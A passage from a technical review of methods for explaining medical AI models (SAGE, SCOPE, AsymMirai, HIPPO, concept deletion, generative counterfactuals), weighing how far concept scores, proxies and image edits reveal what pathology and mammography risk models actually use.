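Even the direction of an association is unreliable at this level. The bladder result is an average over five test groups, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With an average of 0.53, the C-index must have been below 0.5 in at least one group, where patients predicted to do better tended to do worse. A concept that SAGE scores as favourable in that group may well be linked to worse outcomes. One remedy is to set a minimum accuracy before explaining a model. Lazard and colleagues did this with their own method,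 dropping the nine of 35 molecular classification tasks in which the AUC was not above 0.6. A similar limit for the C-index would exclude three of SAGE's seven cancer types (bladder, lung and cervix).

### SCOPE: a long list and a sparse decomposition

SCOPE, a method by Lazard and colleagues, explains classifiers, not survival models. Its list has 989 terms, taken from the captions of about a million pathology images. A language model removed diagnoses such as "carcinoma", which would have given away the answer, and kept descriptions such as "signet ring cell".

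With so many terms, cosine similarity has a serious drawback, because many terms have similar embeddings. Suppose "clear cytoplasm" has the direction (1, 0), "clear nucleus" has (0.8, 0.6), and a patch has the embedding (1, 0). The similarities are 1 and 0.8, so both concepts appear to be present. SCOPE instead looks for a small set of terms that together reproduce the embedding, by choosing amounts u₁ to u₉₈₉, none of them negative, that minimise

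‖z − (u₁c₁ + … + u₉₈₉c₉₈₉)‖² + 2λ(u₁ + … + u₉₈₉)

where c₁ to c₉₈₉ are the directions of the terms. In the example, "clear cytoplasm" gets an amount just below 1 and "clear nucleus" gets exactly 0, since it adds nothing to the fit. The penalty λ works as in a sparse autoencoder, but here the directions come from text and training does not change them. Lazard and colleagues set it so that about 25 terms remain per slide. They first subtract the average image embedding from z and the average text embedding from the terms, because vision-language models place images and text in separate regions of the space.

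SCOPE decomposes the pooled embedding of the whole slide, which takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 67 seconds for decomposing every patch of an average slide. The classifier's last layer is linear, with weights w and a constant b, so its output splits into

output = u₁(c₁ · w) + … + u₉₈₉(c₉₈₉ · w) + ρ + b

Each concept's contribution is the amount of the concept times c · w, the sensitivity to that concept as TCAV defines it. The residual ρ is the part of the output that the concepts do not reproduce. For example, if three concepts contribute 1.1, 0.6 and −0.3, the residual is 0.4 and the constant is 0.2, the output is their sum, 2.0.

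The sum is exact because ρ is defined as whatever is left over. It would be exact even for randomly chosen amounts, so its exactness is not evidence that the concepts are right.

Lazard and colleagues therefore assembled seven classification tasks, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart, and compared the explanations with pathologist-checked reference descriptions of 11 classes. A language model turned each list of contributions into one to three sentences, and a second step compared these with the reference. Precision is the share of claims that match the reference, recall is the share of reference features that appear in the explanation, and F1 combines the two. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on concept scores calculated patch by patch from the same 989 terms.

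| How the concepts were scored | F1 |
|---|---|
| Concepts picked at random | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity to all terms, for each patch | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms, for each patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse decomposition of each patch | 0.47 |
| SCOPE (sparse decomposition of the pooled embedding) | 0.50 |

The difference between the last two methods is too small to matter. Cosine similarity to all terms, also called dense similarity, did no better than chance, yet the classifier trained on it had an average AUC of 0.88. In the lung cancer task, its AUC was 0.95, but its explanation of squamous cancer had an F1 of 0. This is direct evidence that a model can predict well from concept scores while giving the most weight to the wrong concepts.

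An experiment by Lazard and colleagues on 200 kidney concepts helps to explain why. Dense similarity was better at telling patches with a concept from patches without it, with an average AUC of 0.731 compared with 0.582 for sparse amounts. But for each concept, an average of 83 terms on the list also picked out its patches (with an AUC of at least 0.65) when scored by dense similarity, compared with only 1.9 when scored by sparse amounts. The sparse method therefore leaves the classifier far fewer wrong concepts to choose from.

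An F1 of 0.50 is still modest. SCOPE's average precision was 0.45, so more than half of its claims were not in the reference. Some of these may be true details that a short reference omits, but others are clearly wrong. The explanation for clear-cell kidney cancer correctly included clear cells and fine blood vessels, but it also included features of sebaceous glands, which belong to the skin. The language model's grading seems reasonably sound. A pathologist graded 47 of the explanations, and the resulting F1 values correlated with the language model's at 0.87, although the pathologist was somewhat stricter with SCOPE (0.44 against 0.52).

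The summary also favours concepts that are common across slides, because SCOPE averages each contribution over all slides. Suppose one concept adds 0.5 to the model's output for every slide, and another adds 2 for a tenth of the slides and nothing for the rest. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so the first ranks higher, but only the second explains any of the difference between slides. Ranking concepts by how much their contributions vary would be closer to explained variance.

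Dropping the residual shows how well the models can classify from the concepts alone. The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93. On slides from another collection, Lazard and colleagues found larger drops for a breast cancer task (from 0.84 to 0.75) and a colon cancer task (from 0.80 to 0.68), but the AUC stayed at 0.97 for lung cancer. The outputs also shifted, so the usual cut-off between classes no longer worked for some tasks without recalibration.

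The AUC is again too lenient a test of fidelity. Lazard and colleagues also fitted a straight line between the original outputs and the outputs without the residual. R² ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across tasks, so in the worst case the concept part did not account for more than a quarter of the variance in the output.

Extending SCOPE's list to 3,346 terms from the same captions did not raise the F1, but adding the terms needed to match the reference descriptions raised it from 0.50 to 0.55. For one type of liver cancer, where seven features in the reference description were missing from the list, the F1 rose to 0.72. In a real search for new features, nobody would know which terms to add.

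The tumour adipose feature from the colorectal study shows the problem with a short list. SAGE's 25 terms include "adipocytes", "cancer cells" and "poor differentiation", but none for tumour cells next to fat. SAGE also averages each term separately over the slide. If similarity rises in proportion to area and all patches get equal attention, a slide with tumour filling half its patches and fat filling the other half gets the same scores as a slide where every patch is half tumour and half fat. SAGE could therefore link fat and cancer cells separately to predicted survival without showing that what matters is whether they are side by side.

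### What SCOPE's results mean for SAGE

| | SAGE | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Models explained | Survival models | Classifiers |
| List | 25 terms chosen with a pathologist | 989 terms from image captions |
| Patient's or slide's score for a concept | Attention-weighted cosine similarity | Sparse amount times effect on the output |
| Main vision-language model | CONCH | PathGen-CLIP-L |
| Summary across the group | Rank correlation with the predictions | Average contribution |
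| Main check | C-index of a text-only model, known biology | Reference descriptions of each class |

SAGE relies on dense similarity, which did no better than random concepts in tests by Lazard and colleagues. It also relies mainly on CONCH, which did worst of the three vision-language models they tried with SCOPE. The F1 was 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, although all three classified slides well. These results give reason to doubt SAGE's concept names, but they don't show that the names are wrong.

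The length of the list makes a large difference. If 83 of 989 terms respond to the patches of a typical concept, the same proportion of a 25-term list is about two. Terms chosen to cover different features may overlap even less, though SAGE's list includes closely related terms such as "lymphocytes" and "lymphoid aggregates". SAGE also ranks patients by one term at a time instead of training a classifier to choose among the similarities, and dense similarity did better than the sparse amounts at detecting a single concept.

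The comparison of vision-language models used the sparse decomposition, so it does not directly test SAGE either. CONCH may split an embedding into 25 terms poorly and still rank patches adequately by their similarity to "necrosis". In SAGE's own text-only test, CONCH did better than MUSK. But that test measures how well the similarities predict survival, and the lung cancer example shows that this can be poor evidence of whether the names are accurate. Lamane and colleagues also found that CONCH and MUSK agreed more on which patches show broad tissue patterns than on which show fine cellular details, so results for terms such as "nucleolar enlargement" deserve more caution.

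Prognosis also differs from classification in that it has no reference descriptions like the one for squamous lung cancer. Researchers could still test SAGE, with its own 25 terms and CONCH, on classifiers whose classes have known defining features, to see whether the most strongly correlated terms describe those features.

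## When a feature that fits the score is not what the model uses

A correctly named concept can follow a model's score closely just because it varies with something the model uses, even if the model does not use the concept itself. Such a concept is called a proxy.

Suppose a model's risk score depends only on feature A, the share of the tumour that has lost its glands. At one hospital, A has a correlation of 0.9 with feature B, the share of scar-like stroma. A regression of the score on B alone has an R² of 0.9², or 0.81, so B looks like a nearly complete explanation. At another hospital, where the correlation is only 0.3, a refitted regression has an R² of 0.09, although the model has not changed. If researchers applied the first hospital's equation there without refitting it, R² would be −0.27.

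If researchers could measure A perfectly, adding it to the regression would expose B as a proxy, because B's coefficient would be zero. But cluster shares and concept scores are imperfect measurements. Suppose the measurement of A has a correlation of 0.9 with the true amount of A, and its errors are unrelated to B.

| Inputs to the regression | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | R² = 0.81 | R² = 0.09 |
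| Measurement of A alone | R² = 0.81 | R² = 0.81 |
| Both | R² = 0.90, coefficients 0.50 (A) and 0.50 (B) | R² = 0.81, coefficients 0.88 (A) and 0.06 (B) |

At the first hospital, B gets exactly as much credit as A, the feature the model uses, and stepwise selection would pick one of them first by chance. The difference appears only at the second hospital, where A and B often occur separately. Researchers who can alter the images don't need a second hospital, because they can change B without changing A.

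### Mirai and AsymMirai

Several groups have tried to find out what Mirai, a prognostic model, responds to. Mirai predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from the four mammograms (breast X-rays) of a screening examination, two of each breast. Adam Yala and colleagues published it in 2021 and trained it on mammograms from 56,786 patients. A convolutional network turns each image into a grid of features. A transformer, a second network that can combine features in almost any way, then computes the risk from the features of all four images.

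In 2024, a group at Duke University replaced the transformer with a much simpler calculation and called the result AsymMirai. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network, flips the features of one breast so that the two sides line up, and measures how much they differ at each position p. In simplified form, this is

d(p) = ‖L(p) − R(p)‖

where L(p) and R(p) are the lists of features for the left and right breast. AsymMirai takes the area with the largest difference in each of the two views, and the average of the two differences is its score.

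The group tested both models on screening examinations from Emory University. AsymMirai's score had a correlation of 0.68 with Mirai's one-year risk and 0.70 with its risks for two to five years. The squared correlations are just under 0.5, so a straight line based on left-right difference reproduces just under half of the variance in Mirai's predictions. The models are closer in accuracy than these correlations might suggest.

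| Period | Patients | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai did significantly better than AsymMirai in every row when the two were compared directly on the same women, even though their confidence intervals overlap. AsymMirai still keeps 85 per cent of Mirai's above-chance performance at one year and 76 per cent at five years. The models agree less about individual women. If the scores were roughly normal, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that slightly fewer than half of the women in Mirai's top tenth were also in AsymMirai's.

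The scores of two models that predict the same outcome correlate to some extent for that reason alone, but the effect is tiny here because only 236 of the 16,314 women later developed cancer. If the two scores had nothing in common except being higher for those women, their correlation would be about 0.02.

The two models must therefore respond to some of the same things in the images, as expected given that they share a convolutional network. A lesion in one breast produces strong features on that side. AsymMirai registers these as a difference between the breasts, but Mirai's transformer might respond to the lesion itself. Asymmetry would then be a proxy for the lesion, and it would fit Mirai's score well because most lesions are on one side only.

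A separate experiment by the Duke group provides better evidence. They gave Mirai examinations that showed the same breast on both sides, with one side mirrored. Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even when the breast had a lesion that called for follow-up. If Mirai responded only to lesions, it should not have given a low score to an examination that showed the lesion twice. Some difference between the sides therefore seems necessary for a high score. However, no real patient has perfectly matching breasts, so Mirai's response to these images may not reflect how it normally works. The experiment also doesn't show that Mirai uses the largest local difference, as AsymMirai does.

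The Duke group accept that Mirai doesn't rely on asymmetry alone, and that they cannot explain its prediction when it disagrees with AsymMirai. In one of their examples, a woman had implants in both breasts, but one of her images left out the implant. This created an artificial difference, and AsymMirai gave her a moderate risk. Mirai put her at the 20th percentile, and she did not develop cancer.

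AsymMirai's most striking result, a three-year AUC of 0.92, has little bearing on Mirai because it measures how well AsymMirai predicts cancer, not how closely it follows Mirai. The result comes from 183 women for whom AsymMirai highlighted almost the same spot in consecutive screenings. They were part of a group of 549, of whom only five developed cancer, so the figure also depends on very few cases.

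### Later analyses of Mirai

*Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai Mammographic Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (2025) tested a different explanation on images from the same Emory collection. It matched 512 of Mirai's features with findings that radiologists recognise, then built one model from 18 features that respond to calcifications (small calcium deposits) and another from 18 that respond to masses. Among women with no cancer in the first six months, the calcification model had a five-year AUC of 0.66, the same as Mirai, while the mass model had 0.57. When the task included cancers already present at screening, the calcification model had a one-year AUC of 0.76 and Mirai had 0.81. A radiologist's review confirmed that Mirai uses benign calcifications to predict risk.

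Calcifications are thus at least as plausible an explanation for Mirai's long-term predictions as asymmetry. The two explanations are compatible, since calcifications in one breast also make the breasts differ. But the calcification model may rank many women differently from Mirai, even though the two models have equal AUCs.

In *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography*, Ramwala (2025) blocked out parts of the feature grid and recorded how Mirai's risk score changed. The 212 examinations came from 68 women, all of whom developed cancer within five years. Small regions accounted for most of the predicted risk, and the sites where doctors later found cancer significantly influenced the score. In other cases, the most influential region showed overlapping blood vessels or a sharp border between dense and less dense tissue. These results support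 AsymMirai's focus on a single small area, but not necessarily its comparison of the left and right breasts.

Mirai may also respond to different features as a cancer develops. In *Longitudinal Interpretability of Deep-Learning based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model*, Klanecek, Wang and colleagues calculated how strongly each breast's pixels influenced the prediction, using 1,210 examinations of patients who developed cancer within six years. They then used the breast with more influence to predict which side would develop cancer. This worked well when the cancer was already detectable (AUC 0.92) and two years before (0.91), but was no better than chance six years before (0.51). One reason may be the training data, which, according to *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, included cancers found at screening or between screenings, although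 Mirai's purpose is not to detect lesions. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise tumours that are already there.

On this evidence, Mirai responds to local abnormalities, which are mostly in one breast when a cancer is close to diagnosis. The mirroring experiment suggests that Mirai also compares the two breasts, but the correlation with AsymMirai could have arisen without such a comparison.

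### A cluster of blurred patches

In the colorectal study, one feature of a cluster may be a proxy for another. Wulczyn and colleagues describe cluster 122 as out-of-focus regions with mostly low-grade tumour that forms tubules. Patients with more of it had lower risk scores, with a coefficient of −0.13 in the first validation set. In the second set the coefficient was −0.29 but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, perhaps because few of the later slides had much blur.

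The model might give these patches low scores because they show low-grade tumour, because they are blurred, or for both reasons. A regression on cluster shares cannot separate these possibilities, since every patch in the cluster adds to the same percentage. A larger study would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

Cluster 122 has an average score of −0.86, almost the same as the −0.87 of the cluster whose patches show low-grade tumour with tubules in focus, as we would expect if only the tumour affected the score. However, blur can hide the single cells and tiny groups that mark a dangerous tumour. Some of the blurred patches might therefore contain higher-grade tumour than the pathologists could see, and the model might score them too low for the same reason. Comparing sharp and blurred scans of the same tissue would help show whether blur affects the scores.

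The answer affects whether a blurred scan could make a dangerous tumour look safer. Suppose 10 per cent of a patient's patches fall in the TAF cluster and have its average score of 2.76. If a scanner fault blurred them and the model then scored them like cluster 122, the patient's average patch score would fall by 0.36. This would not happen if the model responded only to the tumour's grade and could still detect it through the blur.

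### The signature of the hospital

Slides also differ between hospitals in ways that are harder to see than blur, such as the shade of the stain, the thickness of the section and the way the scanner stores the image. In 2021, Frederick Howard and colleagues examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, which collected tissue from many hospitals. Networks could easily identify the hospital that had supplied a slide, even after the usual corrections for colour. Survival also differed between hospitals, so a network can improve its predictions by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues warn that testing such a model on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data overstates its accuracy.

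A signature of this kind can make a wrong explanation look biologically sensible. Suppose one hospital treats more advanced tumours and also uses a darker stain, and the model responds only to the stain. Patients from that hospital have higher scores and more poorly differentiated tumour, so a regression on tissue clusters attributes their scores to the tumour. The clusters all show real tissue, and each association is in the direction textbooks describe. Fitting the regression separately within each hospital would reveal the mistake, because the association would disappear. SAGE's seven survival models also come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so hospital differences could account for part of its concept correlations.

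All the slides in the colorectal study came from one hospital and one type of scanner, so differences between hospitals cannot explain its results. But the slides span almost thirty years, and staining may have changed in that time. The first validation set covers the same years as the training data, so it would share any such changes. The ten clusters fitted the later patients equally well, which is mildly reassuring, although refitting the coefficients could have compensated for some of the change. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs to be tested on patients from other places.

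Mirai may depend on equipment in a similar way, but the evidence is weak. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, reports a C-index of 0.63 on Hologic mammography machines and 0.55 on IMS machines. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

### Rival explanations, incomplete descriptions and unusual patients

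Even without blur or hospital effects, a good fit leaves room for rival explanations. A feature with a correlation of 0.70 with the score explains 49 per cent of the variance. Another feature, entirely unrelated to it, could explain another 49 per cent, and each would look equally good alone. More generally, if two explanations both have the same R², the correlation between their predictions can be as low as

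2R² − 1

For the ten clusters in the first colorectal validation set, with an R² of 0.57, the lower limit is 0.14. A different set of features could therefore fit the model's scores equally well and still rank patients very differently. With an R² of 0.80, the limit rises to 0.60. These are worst cases, and two explanations based on the same slides would normally agree much more, but a moderate R² does little to rule out other explanations.

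A cluster's written description can also leave out what its patches have in common. In the colorectal study, the review form apparently had no entry for image quality. The pathologists noticed the blur in cluster 122 because it was obvious, but they might not have mentioned a slight colour difference that the model also responded to.

TAF raises a similar doubt about which aspect of the tissue the model uses. Its name refers to tumour cells and fat, but Wulczyn and colleagues point out that the patches also resemble the ragged edge of a tumour growing into its surroundings. The model might respond to that edge, and the fat might be there only because the tumour has grown into it. A pathologist could therefore apply the name correctly to every patch and still be wrong about why the model gives them such high scores.

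An explanation can also be useless for a small group of patients without lowering the overall R² much. For example, if the typical error is 0.4 standard deviations for 98 per cent of patients and 1.4 for the other 2 per cent, who have a rare type of tumour, the overall R² is 0.80. If the explanation worked as well for the rare tumours as for the rest, R² would rise only to 0.84. Unusual patients are often the ones for whom a doctor most wants an explanation.

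An explanation can work less well for a large group of patients. Among Black women, who made up about two fifths of the test patients, AsymMirai's one-year AUC was 0.73 and Mirai's was 0.82. The gap was smaller among white women (0.84 and 0.89). At five years, the models were almost equal in women under 50 (0.65 and 0.66) but not in women aged 50 to 70 (0.65 and 0.72). The intervals are wide, and a difference in AUC is only an indirect sign of a difference in scores. Still, asymmetry seems to leave out more of what makes Mirai accurate in some women than in others.

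### Rudin's objection and the reply

Cynthia Rudin, one of the two senior researchers behind AsymMirai, argued in a 2019 article that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that matched a model for every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor cannot tell whether it is wrong for the current patient. An explanation may also reproduce the model's predictions using quite different features. Rudin therefore recommends models whose own calculations people can follow, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

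Her premise is a little too strong for the colorectal model, whose score is an average of patch scores. A list of those patch scores explains the result exactly and is much simpler than the whole network. But the list does not show why a patch scored high, and the errors arise when someone uses a cluster or a concept to explain that.

A clinic could partly follow Rudin's advice by using AsymMirai in place of Mirai. The area AsymMirai highlights would then be the actual source of the score, so how well the model imitates Mirai would no longer matter. A radiologist who saw the highlighted area fall on an implant could disregard the prediction. However, AsymMirai's AUC is 0.04 to 0.05 lower than Mirai's. Its calculation is also only partly open to inspection, because the features it compares come from Mirai's convolutional network and were not chosen for their meaning.

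Rudin's argument applies to auditing a model and to using its explanation for an individual patient. It is much weaker when the aim is to discover new signs of disease, because researchers can test a candidate sign on new patients whether or not the model uses it. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) shows how an approximate explanation can be useful in this way. It builds on the finding about asymmetry with a new risk model that uses several screenings of the same woman and gives more weight to the area of greatest asymmetry if it stays in nearly the same place. Researchers can test whether this improves predictions by checking which women develop cancer, even if Mirai itself ignores asymmetry. A misleading explanation could still waste effort by suggesting poor candidates.

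An approximation can also help an auditor by suggesting errors to look for. The Duke group saw from AsymMirai's highlighted areas that poor positioning of the breast can create a false difference between the sides. AsymMirai predicted high risk for this reason in one woman who did not develop cancer, and Mirai put her at the 84th percentile. Positioning is therefore worth testing in Mirai too. The test is necessary because Mirai may not share AsymMirai's errors. In the woman whose image left out an implant, the same kind of false difference caused an error in AsymMirai but apparently not in Mirai.

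This reply to Rudin holds only when the approximation suggests an error. An auditor can then confirm the error by testing the model itself, even if the approximation is poor. If the approximation suggests no errors, the auditor has learned little about Mirai, because the approximation leaves more than half of the variance in Mirai's scores unexplained, and a fault could lie in that part.

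## Testing an explanation by changing the image or the representation

An auditor can test whether a model uses a feature by changing only that feature and running the model again. In the earlier example, where the score depended only on gland loss but scar-like stroma also fitted it well, adding stroma to an image without changing the glands would not change the score. To separate the two features with a regression, the auditor needs patients who have one without the other.

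Innani and colleagues say that an explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted feature changes the model's prediction. Lamane and colleagues recalculated SAGE's concept scores with equal weights, but this does not test causal validity because it changes the explanation and not the model's input. Researchers have changed the input by removing patches from slides, altering embeddings and generating new images, but each of these edits can change more than the intended feature.

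### Removing patches from an average

Suppose 10 per cent of a slide's patches fall in a high-risk cluster and have an average score of 2, while the other patches average 0. With plain average pooling, the patient's score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. If an analyst removes the cluster, the remaining patches make up the whole average and the score falls to 0. In general, removing a share p of the patches changes the score by

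−p(m − r)

where m is the average score of the removed patches and r is the average of the rest.

Suppose a regression across patients gives this cluster a coefficient of 0.05 per percentage point. It predicts that the score will fall by 0.5 when ten percentage points are removed, but the score falls by only 0.2. Both figures can be right, because patients with 10 per cent of the cluster may score 0.5 higher than patients with none even though the cluster's patches account for only 0.2 of the difference. The other 0.3 comes from differences in the rest of the tissue that are correlated with the cluster.

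Removing a cluster also gives the remaining patches more weight, so the change in score depends on the rest of the slide. If the other patches averaged 2.5, the slide would score 2.45, and removing the same cluster would raise the score to 2.5. To make results comparable across slides, an analyst can replace the cluster with the same reference tissue in every slide, but the choice of reference then affects the size of the change.

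With attention pooling and a linear last layer, the formula still holds if p is the removed patches' share of the attention and m and r are attention-weighted averages. Removing patches with high attention can therefore raise the score if they score lower than the rest. If non-linear layers follow the pooling, the formula does not apply and the analyst has to rerun the model.

### HIPPO

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) developed patch removal into a general method called HIPPO. It takes a trained model and a slide's patch embeddings, removes some patches or adds others from another slide, and measures the change in the prediction. This works because the model treats a slide as an unordered set of patches of any size. The analyst can choose the patches using a pathologist's annotations, their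 attention scores, or a search that repeatedly removes the patch with the largest effect. Covering tissue with a solid colour is riskier because, as Innani and colleagues warn, it creates artefacts unlike any tissue.

Two of the tasks were prognostic. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained survival models on slides from 956 patients with breast cancer (C-index 0.667) and 230 with melanoma (0.557). They then took the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk and removed the 1 per cent of patches with the most attention. This raised the predicted risk in 40 per cent of these breast slides and 45 per cent of these melanoma slides, so the patches with the most attention had been lowering it. The search found patches that increased the risk in all of these slides. However, it selects patches by their effect on the score, which gives it an advantage over attention in this comparison.

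They also tested tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells inside the tumour that pathologists already associate with a better prognosis. The table shows the average predicted risk, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the slides | Breast cancer | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Adding lymphocyte patches from low-risk slides to high-risk slides | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.25 |
| Removing lymphocyte patches from low-risk slides | 0.002 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.126 |

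Removing the lymphocytes raised the average predicted risk by 179 per cent in breast cancer and 98 per cent in melanoma, but the scores started so low that they stayed far below those of high-risk slides. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that other features also kept the predicted risk low.

The additions had a much larger effect, but they changed more than the number of lymphocytes. A patch qualified if it contained more than 20 cells, including more than ten immune cells and more than five tumour cells. Each added patch also introduced tumour cells from a low-risk patient and the staining of that patient's slide. Adding lymphocyte-poor patches from the same low-risk slides would show how much these other differences matter.

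Another of their experiments avoids the problem by copying each high-risk melanoma slide's own lymphocyte patches. Doubling them lowered the predicted risk by 2 per cent, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 21 per cent. Patches from low-risk patients lowered it by 59 per cent. A hundredfold increase would turn a slide with 1 per cent lymphocyte patches into one with about 50 per cent, so the number of lymphocyte patches may explain only part of the 59 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because copying has no effect on a slide without lymphocyte patches.

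Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, applied HIPPO to 14 models that predict a gene-based recurrence score from slides, a task that is only indirectly prognostic. Removing the tumour from slides with a high predicted risk lowered the prediction in every model, by 0.12 to 1.77 standard deviations. Keeping only the tumour made no significant difference in seven models and slightly raised the prediction in most of the others. They conclude that tumour tissue is necessary for a high-risk prediction and, in most models, sufficient.

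The first half of that conclusion needs some caution. The models were trained only on slides from women with breast cancer, so a slide with no tumour is unlike their training data. Their predictions for such slides may be low for reasons that have little to do with how they make predictions for real patients. A model that detects metastases in lymph nodes does not have this problem, because its training data include many slides without tumour.

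### When a removal changes nothing

A model may use a piece of tissue even if removing it doesn't change the score. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues show this with a diagnostic model that detects metastases. It classified all 129 test slides correctly, but after they removed every patch that touched a tumour, it still classified 27 per cent of the 49 positive slides as positive. Removing another millimetre of tissue around the tumours reduced this to 12 per cent. The model does respond to tumour, since adding tumours to normal slides produced a positive result 98 per cent of the time, but in some slides the surrounding tissue is apparently enough for a positive result.

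Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to any slide with feature A or feature B, and 0 to the rest. If a slide has both, removing either one leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither. Such redundancy is probably common in prognosis, where gland loss, stroma and small groups of tumour cells often occur together. Analysts should therefore also remove features in combination. Averaging each feature's effect over the possible orders of removal, as Yeh and colleagues do with their completeness score, would give A and B half the credit each.

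An edit can also be too small to have a visible effect. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a single tumour patch to 80 normal slides, the same detector missed it in 33 of them.

Conversely, a clear effect in one slide may not occur in others. Another detector missed a metastasis in a slide where its attention was mostly on fat, and removing the fat corrected the error. But when Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added this fat to the other 48 positive slides, only one prediction changed from correct to incorrect.

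### Deleting a concept's direction

Removing patches cannot separate features that occur in the same patch. In the colorectal study, it could not show whether the model responds to the blur or the tubules in cluster 122, or to the fat or the tumour's edge in TAF. Researchers can try to separate such features inside the representation. If v is a concept's direction, with length 1, they replace each embedding h with

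h′ = h − (h · v)v

and let the rest of the model compute a new score. The new embedding has no component along v. If the last layer computes β · z from the pooled embedding z, deleting v from z changes the score by

−(β · v)(z · v)

This is the model's sensitivity to the concept, as in TCAV, times the amount of the concept in this patient, with the sign reversed.

This test is reliable only if the direction represents the concept accurately. Suppose the last layer uses only gland loss, so β = (1, 0), and stroma has the direction (0, 1). A patient with z = (2, 1) scores 2, and deleting the stroma direction leaves the score at 2. But if most of the example patches for stroma also show gland loss, a classifier trained on them may give the direction (0.6, 0.8). Deleting this direction changes z to (0.8, −0.6), and the score falls to 0.8. The drop could be mistaken for evidence that the model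 relies on stroma, when it results from the correlation between the two features in the example patches. Training the classifier to separate stroma from other tissue, with the same mix of patches with and without gland loss in both groups, would give a better direction.

The altered embedding in this example also has a negative amount of stroma, which no real patient has. Setting the component along v to its average across patients, instead of zero, changes the embeddings less on average. The opposite error occurs when the network represents the concept along several directions, because deleting one leaves most of the information. A new classifier trained on the altered embeddings would reveal this error, because it would still detect the concept.

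In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested a language model this way. They deleted directions in its representation that carried grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. How easily a classifier could read a property from the representation did not indicate how much deleting it hurt these predictions. If prognostic models behave similarly, finding a concept in an embedding is weak evidence that the score depends on it.

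### Generating an altered image

Generated images let people see what has changed, which they can't do by looking at an altered embedding. In an early medical example, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eye photographs and chest X-rays. The eight tasks included detecting cataracts, low haemoglobin and high blood pressure, but none was prognostic.

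StylEx trains an image generator to reproduce each photograph while preserving the classifier's output. It then changes the generator's internal settings one at a time and measures how the classifier's prediction changes. Lang and colleagues ranked the settings by the share of images in which the prediction changed by more than 0.15. They discarded settings that pushed predictions in opposite directions, because such edits might have produced unrealistic images. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then interpreted the altered images.

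Some of the edits showed known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others showed that eye make-up affected the prediction of low haemoglobin, and that underexposure made a chest X-ray more likely to be classified as abnormal. An auditor would want to know about such effects, but the method would be hard to apply to prognosis in its current form. Lang and colleagues used only classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, to ensure that there was something meaningful to explain, and this threshold would have excluded the colorectal model, which had an AUC of 0.70.

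Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one that adds lesions to an image of a healthy retina while preserving the blood vessels, so that a disease classifier changes its decision. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applied diffusion models to tissue images, though according to *SCALE* the method edits single patches.

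SCALE extends the edits to whole slides. It starts with the sparse autoencoder feature that differs most between the two classes of interest, for example normal colon and colon cancer. It averages the sparse codes of the ten patches that activate this feature most strongly, giving a prototype p. A patch's own code z then moves towards the prototype:

z′ = (1 − s)z + sp

with s usually 0.9. The method converts z′ back into an embedding and mixes 10 per cent of it with 90 per cent of the original. A diffusion model generates a new patch from the mixture, using the surrounding tissue as context. Finally, the embedding network processes the new patches and the attention model makes a new prediction for the slide.

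*SCALE* reports results for 134 slides and nine changes of class, none of them prognostic. Editing about 6 per cent of the patches brought the predicted probability of colon cancer close to 1, while kidney cancer required editing about 25 per cent. For head and neck tumours changed from HPV-negative to HPV-positive, the predicted probability of HPV-positive passed 0.5 only after edits to half of the patches, and reached about 0.7 after edits to all of them.

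Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists assessing each case. In 58 of the 60 assessments, they judged that the edited image fitted the intended class better than the original did. In 55, they found it more plausible than the images from two simpler methods. These assessments support the view that the visible changes fit the intended class, but an image can be more plausible than the alternatives and still not pass for real tissue.

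The prototype also contains every other feature its ten patches share, so the edit can change several features at once. *SCALE* reports that changing only the chosen feature often damaged the image or altered unrelated tissue. An analyst may therefore have to choose between changing only that feature and keeping the image realistic. To test TAF, an edit would have to replace the fat but keep the tumour cells and the ragged edge, which is more precise than anything *SCALE* demonstrates.

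### Control tests

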